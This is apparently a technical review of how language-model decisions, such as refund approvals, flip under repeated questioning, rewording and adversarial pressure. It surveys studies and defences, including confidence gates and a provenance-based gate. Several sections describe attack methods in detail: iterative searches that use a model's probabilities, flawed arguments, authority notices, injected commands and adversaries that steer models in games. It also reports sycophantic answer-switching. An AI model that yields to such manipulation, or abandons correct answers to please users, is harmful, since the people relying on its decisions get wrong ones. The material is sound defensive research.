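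There is some evidence that certain answers are more likely to flip than others. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) followed each correct answer with eight different challenges in random order. Claude 4.5 answered 664 questions correctly at first and kept the right answer throughout on 317. If every answer had the same chance of flipping at each turn, that chance would be about 8.8%. We would then expect at most 81 questions to go from right to wrong, back to right and wrong again, even if every wrong answer recovered at once. The published counts put 140 questions in the categories with at least that many changes, so instability seems to be concentrated in certain questions. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the counts for some of the other models don't quite fit their published accuracy.

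The chain also assumes that only the latest answer matters, but the model's input is the whole conversation. A model that has gone from "approve" to "refuse" and back has a different input from one that has answered "approve" throughout. He and colleagues' curves also cast doubt on the chain, because accuracy moved up and down between turns. They attribute this to the models' uncertainty on certain problems. But independent changes on thousands of questions should largely cancel out, and a chain with small p and q approaches its limit smoothly, so the fluctuations may mean that p and q changed.

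Reporting p and q separately for each turn would avoid these problems and show whether the tenth follow-up harms the model's answers as much as the first.

### Can a model's internal state predict a change?

He and colleagues also looked inside Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 26 layers, for signs that its answer was about to change. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical formula, to predict from these numbers whether the answer would change at the next turn. The test set had equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

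With "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.89 by the third layer and then stayed level. With "You are wrong", it never exceeded 0.58. "Are you sure?" produced too few changed answers to train a probe. He and colleagues hope such a probe could warn users before an answer changes.

A score that peaks by the third of 26 layers may reflect something simple, such as the letter the model gave last time or the length of the conversation. If so, the probe would still be useful as a warning, but it would reveal little about whether the model is uncertain. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a shop that rents a hosted model doesn't have.

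### Helpful and harmful revisions

When a model is questioned again, it may correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure combines the two. Saadat and Nemzer counted them separately in *Certainty robustness* (2026). They gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!".

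| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 spoiled, 6 repaired) | 114 (30 spoiled, 11 repaired) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 spoiled, 10 repaired) | 49 (93 spoiled, 11 repaired) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 spoiled, 7 repaired) | 166 (14 spoiled, 11 repaired) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 spoiled, 12 repaired) | 77 (14 spoiled, 18 repaired) |

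GPT-5.2 and Claude performed almost equally well at first. When challenged with "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2's performance collapsed while Claude looked stable, but "You are wrong!" made Claude's performance collapse and hurt GPT-5.2 less. A tester who used only one of these challenges would therefore have favored whichever model handled it better.

The smaller changes are weak evidence that the challenge had an effect. By McNemar's test, chance could easily explain the net gains of Gemini and Llama after "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer also don't report rerunning the first question, so some of Claude's 19 changes may be unrelated to the challenge. But ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain 72 spoiled answers out of 133.

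Saadat and Nemzer also combine the two turns in a robustness score, with two points for a question answered correctly both times and one point for a question answered correctly once. The total is the number of right first answers plus the number of right second answers, so the score equals the average of the two accuracies, although they present it as more informative than accuracy. The separate counts in the table are much more useful, because the score doesn't distinguish changing a right answer to a wrong one from changing a wrong answer to a right one.

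### Longer and more misleading pressure

GPT-5.2 had a far lower flip rate in the test by Li, Krishnan and Padman, which used 700 factual multiple-choice questions and nine models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5.2 kept its right answer through all eight challenges on 500 of 576 questions. The questions are probably one reason for the difference, since a model may be less likely to abandon a fact than the result of a long calculation. The two studies may also have let the model reason for different lengths of time.

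Eight of the nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, the older model used for comparison. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy but gave the right answer in only 86% of later turns, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. Several models were more accurate in the follow-ups than at first. The follow-ups appear to cover only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so this increase is not a sign that the models corrected errors, as Li, Krishnan and Padman interpret it.

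For most models, the most damaging message named a specific wrong answer, as in "I think the answer should be B. What do you think?" Claiming to be an expert was the least damaging overall. In the kettle example, "I think you should refuse this" would probably be riskier than "As a refunds expert, I am confident you are wrong".

The order of right and wrong answers matters as well as their number. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, therefore proposed a position-weighted score. It adds up the weights of the turns the model answers correctly, where each turn's weight is the previous turn's weight multiplied by a constant γ between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.4, three turns have weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. A model that is right once and then wrong twice scores 1, while a model that is wrong once and then right twice scores 0.56, although it ends with the correct decision. Because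 γ is below one half, no number of later right answers can make up for an earlier wrong one. The score therefore suits a shop that pays out as soon as the model answers, but not one that waits for the end of the conversation.

*Firm or Fickle?* also compared repeating one message with sending eight different ones. Accuracy stayed fairly steady with the repeated message, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max lost accuracy sharply when the messages varied. Values of p and q measured with one repeated message may therefore be too optimistic for a customer who keeps changing tactics.

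Smaller models can fail almost completely. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions with ten options. The model's accuracy was 31.8% after one message questioning its answer, 9.1% after three, and 4.2% after seven, which is worse than guessing. It may have already abandoned the right option and rarely returned to it while trying the others. Telling it not to agree with statements just because the user made them didn't help, and its accuracy after seven messages was then 2.9%.

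Liu and colleagues also had another model write persuasive arguments for wrong answers, and they conclude that these arguments make the problem worse. Their figures for Llama give little support for this. The model changed its answer in 35.0% of turns when given an argument for a wrong answer, and in 34.2% when given only somebody's opinion.

In the same study, how often Claude Haiku changed its answer depended strongly on whether its first answer was right. It changed its answer in about 10% of turns throughout the conversation when the first answer was right, but the rate climbed to 50% by the fourth turn when the first answer was wrong. Many of the changes after a wrong first answer were probably from one wrong option to another, which a two-state chain can't represent.

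One proposed defence is to write the model's confidence in each answer into the conversation, so that the model can consider it when challenged. In *Firm or Fickle?*, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy in the follow-ups from 71.3% to 74.8%. Li, Krishnan and Padman found no benefit for reasoning models. With GPT-5.1, random confidence values worked slightly better than real ones. The real values were mostly close to 93% and differed little between right and wrong answers, so a confidence gate based on them would also have caught few mistakes.

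### Is the model trying to please the user?

The usual explanation for these changes is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Companies train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Training on such ratings could teach a model to change its answer when a user questions it.

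The FlipFlop results fit this explanation in one respect, since open disagreement changed about twice as many answers as a neutral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's collapse after "You are wrong!" also fits. GPT-5.2's results don't. If the model were changing its answers to please the user, a flat contradiction should change more of them than "Are you sure?", but it changed fewer.

Uncertainty also explains part of the pattern. As with compressed models, wrong answers change more often than right ones. When two answers are nearly tied, almost any new message, even one that expresses no opinion, can change which one the model gives.

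Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute half of the failures they observed to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". But they defined these categories mainly by the message that came before the model changed its answer, so the labels don't establish why it changed. "Self-doubt", for example, covers changes after "Are you sure?" or "I don't agree with you. Think again." The two categories include five of the eight messages, so it isn't surprising that they account for half of the failures.

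Comparing repeated, neutral and persuasive follow-ups can help separate these explanations. *Stability vs. Manipulability* does this for models that act as judges. Sycophancy is most plausible when a model changes its answer only after a persuasive follow-up and switches to the answer the user suggested. He and colleagues' control covers only plain repetition in one model.

### Isn't doubt a reason to reconsider?

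A questioner's doubt is sometimes good evidence of a mistake. Suppose the shop's model is right on 80 of 100 tickets, and a supervisor questions 10% of its right decisions and 60% of its wrong ones. She will question 8 right decisions and 12 wrong ones, so a decision she questions has only a 40% chance of being right, and the model should take her doubt seriously. If a customer would question every decision, right or wrong, his doubt is no evidence of a mistake, and the chance remains 80%.

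In the FlipFlop experiment, the challenge followed every answer, so it gave no evidence about whether the answer was right. In the tests that challenged only correct answers, the doubt was always mistaken. The models had no access to this information. If doubt usually follows a mistake in their training data, as Laban and colleagues suspect, a model that reconsiders may be applying a sensible rule in an artificial situation.

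This objection is a good reason not to count every change as irrational, but it justifies fewer changes than it first seems to, because doubt about an answer doesn't identify the right one. If the model's original choice has a 40% chance of being right and the two other options have 30% each, the model should report less confidence or pass the ticket to a person, but its original choice is still the most likely to be right.

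The model has even less excuse for changing its answer when the user repeats an objection. Suppose it switches from "approve" to "refuse" after "You are wrong", and the user sends the same message again. The user has now rejected both decisions, which suggests that he would object to any answer and, if there are only two options, means that he has contradicted himself. A careful reader would give such messages less and less weight.

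The way models respond to different questioners doesn't look much like weighing evidence either. Laban and colleagues mention research in which children's willingness to change an answer depended on how knowledgeable the questioner seemed. In their own test of models, a claimed PhD caused no more changes than plain disagreement did. In *Firm or Fickle?*, describing the user as friendly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in the follow-ups from about 71% to 64%, even though friendliness is no sign that the user knows the answer. Describing the user as adversarial made little difference.

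A tester can find out whether a model treats doubt as evidence by varying what the doubt implies. One version of the instruction could state that the software sends "Are you sure?" after every decision. Another could state that the message comes from an auditor who has found an error in nine of every ten cases she questions. A model that treats doubt as evidence should rarely change its decision in the first version and often reconsider in the second. A model that never changes its decision would pass the first test but fail the second.

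### The effect of the model's own earlier replies

At each turn, the model reads its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them, along with the user's messages. This matters most when the user provides the facts gradually, because the model may commit to an answer before it has them all. For example, a customer might write first that her kettle is cracked, then give the delivery date, and only then mention that she wants her money back.

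In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues introduced a test that splits complete instructions into pieces and reveals them one message at a time. Models did substantially worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the models' own replies contribute to this drop. They ran five models on 627 such tasks, including maths, programming and database queries, then replayed the finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged".

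Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the final score by 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The replacement also shortens the conversation, which could help by itself, so the researchers also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so the improvement came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening the conversation.

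They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt the result. At least one replacement improved the score in 63.7% of these conversations. That figure resembles a per-case attack success rate, because each conversation had about six replies to try and counted as a success if one replacement helped. They had also selected conversations that had gone badly, which may improve by chance on a second attempt. Replaying the same conversations without edits would show how much of the improvement is due to chance. Most individual replacements changed nothing, so deleting every old reply would be a crude remedy.

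These tasks differ from repeated questioning because each new message contains information the model needs. But they are further evidence that the model's next answer depends on more than the latest message. They suggest a precaution for the shop. When a customer objects to a refusal, the software can add any new facts to the ticket and send it in a new session, without the old decision or the complaint about it. If the customer has supplied no new facts, this reruns the original request.

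## How much more can an opponent find by trying repeatedly?

Suppose a customer asks for a refund two months after his kettle arrived, so the correct decision is "refuse". In an adaptive search, he keeps revising the claim, each time starting from the version that came closest to "approve".

### How the search works

The search needs a measure of how close each attempt came. For questions with several options, Hu and colleagues use

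loss = highest probability of a wrong option − probability of the correct option.

The loss is negative when the decision is right and positive when it is wrong. The table shows the best attempt so far after each round of an invented search on the late claim.

| | "Refuse" | "Approve" | "Pass to a person" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| Round 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
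| Round 2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Round 3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The decision is still "refuse" after the first two rounds, but the rising loss shows which version to keep.

In most of Hu and colleagues' attacks, a second language model proposes up to 24 changes per round after reading the earlier attempts and their losses. The search ends when the decision is wrong by a margin of 0.1 or the query budget runs out.

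A long search can also succeed by luck. In reruns of unchanged questions, Jev gave a wrong answer in 4 of 2,388 calls, a rate of 0.17%. If every call had that chance of error, 1,024 calls on unchanged questions would produce at least one wrong answer 82% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore sent each finished attempt three more times and counted a success only if at least two of the new answers were wrong.

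### Rewording and arguing

JevAdvBench has 862 questions about 71 scenarios, in areas such as customer support and content moderation. The attacker can edit part of the request, usually the text of the case being judged, and can see Jev's probabilities but not its internal workings. Hu and colleagues ran twelve attack methods with budgets of 64 to 1,024 queries per question. A review then removed variants whose edits might have changed the correct answer, leaving 5,586 of 7,802.

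These variants flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. The rates for nine of the methods show how much the type of change matters.

| Change | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries in a successful search |
|---|---|---|
| Options in a different order | 2.4% | 24 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 8.0% | 18 |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 578 |
| Somebody's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 24 |
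| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 24 |
| Notice that claims authority | 86.1% | 24 |
| Direct command | 92.0% | 24 |

Jev was robust to paraphrases and synonyms, even when a program searched for the most damaging ones. Flawed arguments did far more damage, although they should not affect a decision. A filter that looks for commands would miss most of these arguments, because few contained command-like words. When Hu and colleagues excluded those few, the rest still flipped 77.6% of decisions.

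Chun and Elkins found that emotional statements hardly ever changed decisions about loans and triage, which seems to conflict with the result for irrelevant background. But they tested different models and wrote their statements in advance, whereas Hu and colleagues' program tried many pieces of background for each question and kept the most damaging one. A carefully chosen irrelevant statement can change a model's answer even when a typical one does not.

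The overall figure of 46.3% is an average over question-method pairs, so it depends on which methods the benchmark includes. Adding more paraphrases would lower it, and adding more commands would raise it. At least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly.

### What the search added

Hu and colleagues compared the first proposed change with the result of the full search on 465 question-method pairs. The first proposal flipped 13.1% of the decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2% (95% interval: 38.0% to 48.3%).

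About 29% of the decisions had flipped within the first 24 queries. If every query had an independent 13.1% chance of success, 24 queries would flip 97% of them. The much lower result suggests that a given method fails on some questions almost regardless of how often the attacker tries, but succeeds quickly on others.

The search helped rewording the most, because a single rewording almost never worked. It helped commands the least, because about a quarter of them worked on the first try.

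This comparison doesn't show why the search worked so much better. The full search made more attempts, picked the best of them, and used Jev's answers to write new ones. To separate these effects, a tester could give another program the same number of attempts without showing it the answers.

Both versions of the attack assume that the attacker knows the question and its options. The shop's customer may never see the instruction and may learn only that the shop refused his claim. But limiting how often he can resubmit the claim may not help much, because he could practise on his own account with the model's provider, or even on a different model. The variants found on Jev flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open decision models, with no further searching.

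### Where the correct answers came from

For 586 of the 862 questions in JevAdvBench, the reference answer is the one Jev itself gave consistently in ten runs. People reviewed or settled 185 of the other answers, a program computed 50, and three language-model agents settled the remaining 41 by consensus.

The three agents also answered every question without seeing the labels. They agreed with 584 of the 591 labels that originally came from Jev, and Hu and colleagues corrected five of the seven disputed ones. This agreement supports the labels, but language models often make the same mistakes. If Jev and the agents share an error, the benchmark counts Jev's wrong answer as right and counts an edit that corrects it as a successful attack.

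This problem affects Jev's clean accuracy of 92.9% more than its flip rate. Using Jev's answers as labels favors Jev in any accuracy comparison with other models. But a flawed argument shouldn't change a stable decision even if the label is wrong, so a high flip rate is still a sign of weakness.

The review of the edits is a bigger source of uncertainty in the flip rate. Language models decided which variants preserved the correct answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a sample of 52, it agreed with each stage of the review only 65% to 75% of the time. The sample probably included many hard cases, because it contained only successful attacks that had passed the first stage. The review also rejected more than half of the supposedly irrelevant background, often because it contained relevant facts.

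Hu and colleagues give a stricter rate of 32.3%, which counts every rejected variant as a failed attack. An attacker who cared about preserving the answer could replace some rejected variants with valid ones, so a determined opponent may succeed more often than this.

### What happens at the confidence gate

A confidence gate should help if attacks leave the model's confidence low. In the invented search above, the final "approve" has a probability of 0.55 among three options. Jev's formula converts this to a confidence of 0.33, so a gate at 0.8 would send the claim to a person.

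Hu and colleagues tested a gate with a threshold of 0.8 on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong. The table applies their results to 1,000 such tickets, assuming all of them are attacked.

| Outcome | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Carried out automatically, correct | 449 |
| Carried out automatically, wrong | 138 |
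| Sent to a person | 413 |

Of the 587 automatic decisions, 23.5% are wrong. The 413 tickets sent to a person add work for staff, because the shop would otherwise have settled nearly all of them automatically. An opponent who only wants to create a backlog could aim for this outcome without changing any decision.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the share of errors among automatic decisions to 7.9%, but the shop can then automate only 37.7% of the attacked tickets. The most effective attacks cause many more errors than the average attack. At the 0.8 threshold, 98.1% of automatic decisions were wrong after a direct command, and 81.6% after a flawed argument.

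These figures could understate the danger from someone who knows about the gate. The search stopped soon after the decision became wrong, but a customer who wanted automatic payment would continue until the wrong decision also had high confidence. The figures also cover only attacked tickets. If 2% of customers attacked the shop and their attacks did the same average damage, about 3 in every 1,000 tickets would lead to a wrong automatic decision because of an attack.

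### Persuasion without new facts

It is easier to tell whether an attack caused an error if the attacker can't add facts. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Decision* with an attack called LEVER.

Suppose the kettle was sold on an online marketplace, where the seller has to pay for the refund and can comment on the customer's ticket. The correct decision is "approve". If the seller writes that the customer admitted dropping the kettle, he adds a fact, and "refuse" might now be right. If he only argues about how to interpret what the ticket already contains, he changes neither the facts nor the shop's rule, so the correct decision is still "approve". A model that switches to "refuse" has made a mistake, and the tester can tell without judging the merits of the new decision.

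This reasoning works only if the original decision was correct, so LEVER attacks only correct decisions. The attacker can add up to ten short comments, which the software labels as external, and can query the tested model up to 100 times per item. One language model writes the comments, and another rejects any that add a fact about the case, contradict the record, change the question, order the tested model to give a certain answer, or claim authority. The second model isn't given the correct decision or told whether a comment worked.

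LEVER flipped 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions, or 34.7%, past a set margin. A separate model found no violations in 65 of those 75 cases, and counting only these lowers the rate to 30.1%. Two graduate students read 30 of the 75 cases, chosen at random, and there was no case in which both found a new fact. In five reruns, 72 of the 75 flips recurred every time.

The ban on new facts greatly affects how successful other attacks appear. Wang and colleagues also ran JevOut, an earlier attack that may add facts, and it changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions. But 99 of its 125 successes contained new facts, and only 10.9% of the decisions changed without breaking any rule. Some of the other changes may have been reasonable, since new facts can turn the case into a different one.

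Success depended heavily on the task. After the check for violations, LEVER's success rate was 59.7% on questions about long stories, such as who had the best opportunity to commit a crime. It was 17.6% on yes/no questions about a passage and 15.5% on ratings of film reviews. Long stories leave more room for interpretation, and so do loosely worded rules, so a shop that defines "damaged" precisely gives the seller less to argue about.

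That room for interpretation also casts doubt on the correct answers. A film review may not have one indisputable rating on a five-level scale, so a comment could lead to a rating that a reasonable person might have chosen. Wang and colleagues accept that some readers may think that arguing about what a criterion means changes the question. When they removed such arguments, the attack still flipped 15 of 58 decisions, compared with 20 before.

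In another test, on 59 items, the writing model received no information about how Jev had responded to earlier comments. The attack then flipped 19 decisions, compared with 21 to 24 in three runs of the full attack. The search still used Jev's probabilities to choose which comments to build on, so this test doesn't measure the effect of removing all feedback. Better writing seems to matter more than giving the writing model this information. With a stronger language model as the writer, the share of decisions flipped without violations rose from 34% to 58%.

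### Comparing decisions with and without the untrusted text

Wang and colleagues propose a defence, the *Provenance Gate*, that relies on who wrote each piece of text instead of trying to detect manipulation. The software separates trusted entries, such as the original ticket and an auditor's notes, from untrusted ones, such as the seller's comments. It then gets the model's decision without the untrusted entries and compares it with the decision on the full text. If the two differ, the software keeps the decision based on trusted text and reports the attempted change.

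In the marketplace example, the model approves the refund on the original ticket but refuses it after reading the seller's comments. The gate returns "approve". The software already has the decision on the original ticket, so the gate needs no extra query.

If an auditor has added a note, the software has to ask the model again with the note but without the seller's comments, even if the decision on the full text hasn't changed. The note might correct a date, which should change the decision from "refuse" to "approve", but the seller's comments could push the model back to "refuse", so the decision would look unchanged.

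The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev. This follows from the design, because the seller's text can't influence a decision the model makes without reading it. Four defences that added warnings, markers or reminders to the prompt blocked between 41% and 57% of the attacks. Referring low-confidence answers to a person blocked 64%, but would also have referred 26% of the correct decisions on unattacked items.

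When Wang and colleagues repeated the search with the prompt defences in place, the defences did even worse, reducing the number of successful attacks by only 24% to 38%. A test that only replays old attacks can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

The Provenance Gate is little help to the shop when the customer is the one trying to cheat, because the untrusted text is the ticket itself and the model has nothing to judge without it. The defence also can't help if an attacker gets text into the trusted record, and an outsider's correction of a real mistake has no effect unless a trusted reviewer passes it on. It works best when the facts and the arguments come from different sources.

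### Why the results for injected commands range from 1.8% to 92%

Studies of prompt injection on Jev seem to contradict one another. Wang and colleagues say that injected instructions rarely work on decision models, citing a 1.8% success rate from Wu and Lim's *Decision Hijacking* (2026). Lan and colleagues' DecisionRobust reports a success rate of 49.6%, and Hu and colleagues' JevAdvBench reports 92.0%.

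| | Wu and Lim | Lan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.8% | 49.6% | 92.0% |
| Tasks | 510 cases in which a model chooses an agent's action | 1,232 samples, including spam filtering, routing and exam questions | Questions about 71 scenarios, such as support and moderation |
| Where the attacker writes | In content that the agent reads | In the case or the instruction, tested separately | In the case |
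| Attempts | No feedback from Jev's scores | Four fixed commands in each of two places, without feedback | Up to 96 queries, with feedback |
| Meaning of success | Jev chooses the attacker's target | At least one of the eight attempts produces the attacker's target | Jev is wrong in at least two of three fresh calls |

The definition of success explains little of the gap. In DecisionRobust, counting any wrong answer instead of only the attacker's target raises the success rate from 49.6% to 54.4%. In JevAdvBench, both rates are about 92% for Jev, although the target rate covers only questions with named options.

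The number of attempts explains much of the difference between DecisionRobust and JevAdvBench, which used the same version of Jev. In DecisionRobust, individual commands produced the attacker's target in 7.4% to 30.1% of cases, and at least one of the eight commands did so in 49.6%. In JevAdvBench, Hu and colleagues let a program rewrite the command for each question until it worked. About a quarter of commands worked on the first attempt, so single attempts had fairly similar success rates in the two studies.

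The number of attempts can't explain Wu and Lim's low success rate. When they used Jev's scores to improve their attacks, the highest probability they found for the attacker's target doubled on average, but success rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%. The tasks are a more likely explanation. The few successful attacks were linked to small initial margins between Jev's options, or to the attacker having more control over the text Jev read. An agent asked to summarise an email may have almost no reason to choose an unrelated action such as sending money. A support question usually has several plausible answers, so a command may need to change the probabilities much less. Nobody has tested this by running the same attack on both sets of tasks.

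Therefore, none of the three figures is Jev's general rate of vulnerability to injected commands. A developer whose system resembles Wu and Lim's agent tasks has some reason for optimism, but the two higher figures are more relevant to a shop that sorts customers' messages.

### Opponents who adapt over many rounds

In all these attacks, the opponent practises and then submits one finished request. An opponent can also influence a model over a series of decisions. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two games from psychology and economics.

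They first recorded how each model played and trained a small neural network to predict its choices. Next, they trained an adversary against that network, rewarding the adversary whenever the network made the target choice. Finally, the adversary played against the real model and adjusted its moves in response to the model's choices.

The first game was a *two-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. The models had 100 turns to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. The adversary tried to make them choose X, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each planet and could control only their timing.

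| Model | Chose X before | Chose X against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The adversary rewarded the model for choosing X early on, so the model came to prefer X. It then assigned many of Y's rewards to turns when the model was unlikely to choose Y and collect them. GPT-3.5 was harder to steer because it still tried the other planet occasionally.

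A model that sees X give a reward more often has a good reason to choose it, so these choices aren't errors in the same sense as a wrong refund decision. The experiment shows that an opponent who controls the feedback can steer the models, even when the two options offer the same total number of rewards.

Newer models also play predictably. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model a similar game without an adversary. Each planet gave a reward 25% of the time. At temperature zero, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded turns. This habit didn't reduce their expected reward because the planets were equally good. It could make them easy to steer, but the experiment didn't test that.

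The second game in Zhang and colleagues' study was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the model received 20 units of money and chose how many to invest. The adversary received triple the investment and decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible for itself.

That adversary earned 377 units against GPT-3.5, compared with 273 against people in an earlier experiment. GPT-3.5 kept investing even when it got little back. Against Gemini 1.5, the adversary earned 205 units and the model earned 224. Zhang and colleagues regard Gemini as resilient, but it earned only 24 units more than it would have by investing nothing in all ten rounds.

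GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the greedy adversary earned less than they did. They were just as cautious with a fair adversary, which tried to divide the earnings equally, so both sides earned little. People invested more with the fair adversary, and both sides did well.

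## Do more accurate models make more robust decisions?

Suppose the shop is choosing a new model and one candidate gets the most tickets right. If accurate models were always robust, the shop could buy it without testing rewordings, reruns and simulated attacks. Otherwise, that candidate might still change its decision when a customer writes "busted" instead of "cracked".

### The case for relying on accuracy

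One view is that fragile decisions are mostly guesses, so they become rarer as models improve. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 tickets right however they are worded and guesses among three options on the other 60. It guesses right on about 20 of those, so its accuracy is about 60%. A strong model gets 85 right however they are worded and guesses on 15, for an accuracy of about 90%. If the tickets are reworded and both models guess again, the weak one loses about 13 of its 60 right decisions (22%) and the strong one about 3 of its 90 (4%).

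*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a test of nine open models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each of the 100 examples per dataset appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, random strings and different temperatures. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, every model was 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the examples. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with performance.

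Much of that 92.4% probably comes from the contrast between easy and hard datasets. The shop wants to compare models on one task, where accuracy may be a poorer guide to robustness. On one set of yes/no reading questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. But in an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had equal accuracy and almost equal robustness.

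Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also point out that the models were far more consistent than chance would predict. Their chance baseline gives every example the same probability of a right answer. Real examples differ in difficulty, so errors cluster on the hard ones, and the answers to the others all agree. Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether accuracy makes a model robust. Even on the film reviews, 6% to 19% of the examples got a different answer in at least one version, and an opponent could look for those examples.

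### The case for a separate property

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might fail on the same tickets every day, while the other fails unpredictably. Similarly, when Saadat and Nemzer challenged models' answers, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost equal accuracy, but different challenges made each one's accuracy collapse.

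There may even be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Maloyan reviews theoretical and experimental work in which models that are less sensitive to small changes also miss fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy. For example, a model trained to ignore single-letter changes may overlook the difference between "now" and "not". But the trade-off isn't inevitable for changes that leave the correct answer the same, since a model that is always right would still be right after them.

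The most direct evidence comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied harmless edits to popular benchmarks. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure may overstate the disruption, because one swap between neighbours counts as a changed ranking. With eight models, such a swap leaves a rank correlation of 0.93. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after vocabulary changes.

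### Why raw drops and flip rates mislead

A more accurate model has more right answers that a rewording could make wrong, and fewer wrong answers that it could correct. Suppose a rewording makes 10% of any model's right decisions wrong and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. The table shows the effect on two models for 100 tickets.

| | 60% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions spoiled | 6 of 60 | 9 of 90 |
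| Wrong decisions repaired | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Accuracy after the rewording | 62% | 83% |
| Change in accuracy | +2 points | −7 points |
| Switches between right and wrong | 14% | 11% |

The rewording affects both models equally, but the change in accuracy makes the more accurate model look less robust, while the flip rate makes it look more robust. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting, for each model, both the share of right decisions that become wrong and the share of wrong decisions that become right.

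These rates still cover different tickets for each model. The stronger model's 90 right decisions probably include hard tickets that the weaker one got wrong. A tester can compare the models on the same tickets by using only those that both decided correctly. The weaker model may have gotten some of those right by luck, so it is best to choose the tickets with one set of runs and measure the effect of the rewording with another.

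### The 2024 comparison

Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models. Llama 3 and Mixtral were the most accurate overall, but Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, was the most robust.

Most of this result comes from PopQA, a set of factual questions on which Llama 3 and Mixtral got 37% and 39% right, while Flan-T5 got 13%. For each of the seven models, the average change per question across wordings, measured with a version of Cohen's h, was roughly 0.4 times the model's accuracy. A model that misses a question in every wording shows no change, so the more accurate models seem to have changed more mainly because they had more correct answers that rewording could turn wrong.

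On the other two datasets, Llama 3's average movement equals Flan-T5's. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the two most accurate models moved least and the two least accurate moved most. The 2024 comparison is therefore weak evidence that accuracy and robustness are separate.

### Does size help?

Romanou and colleagues tested models of different sizes from the same families, along with two commercial models. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos and extra spaces. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or newlines around the prompt. The last column also covers paraphrases and added context.

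| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
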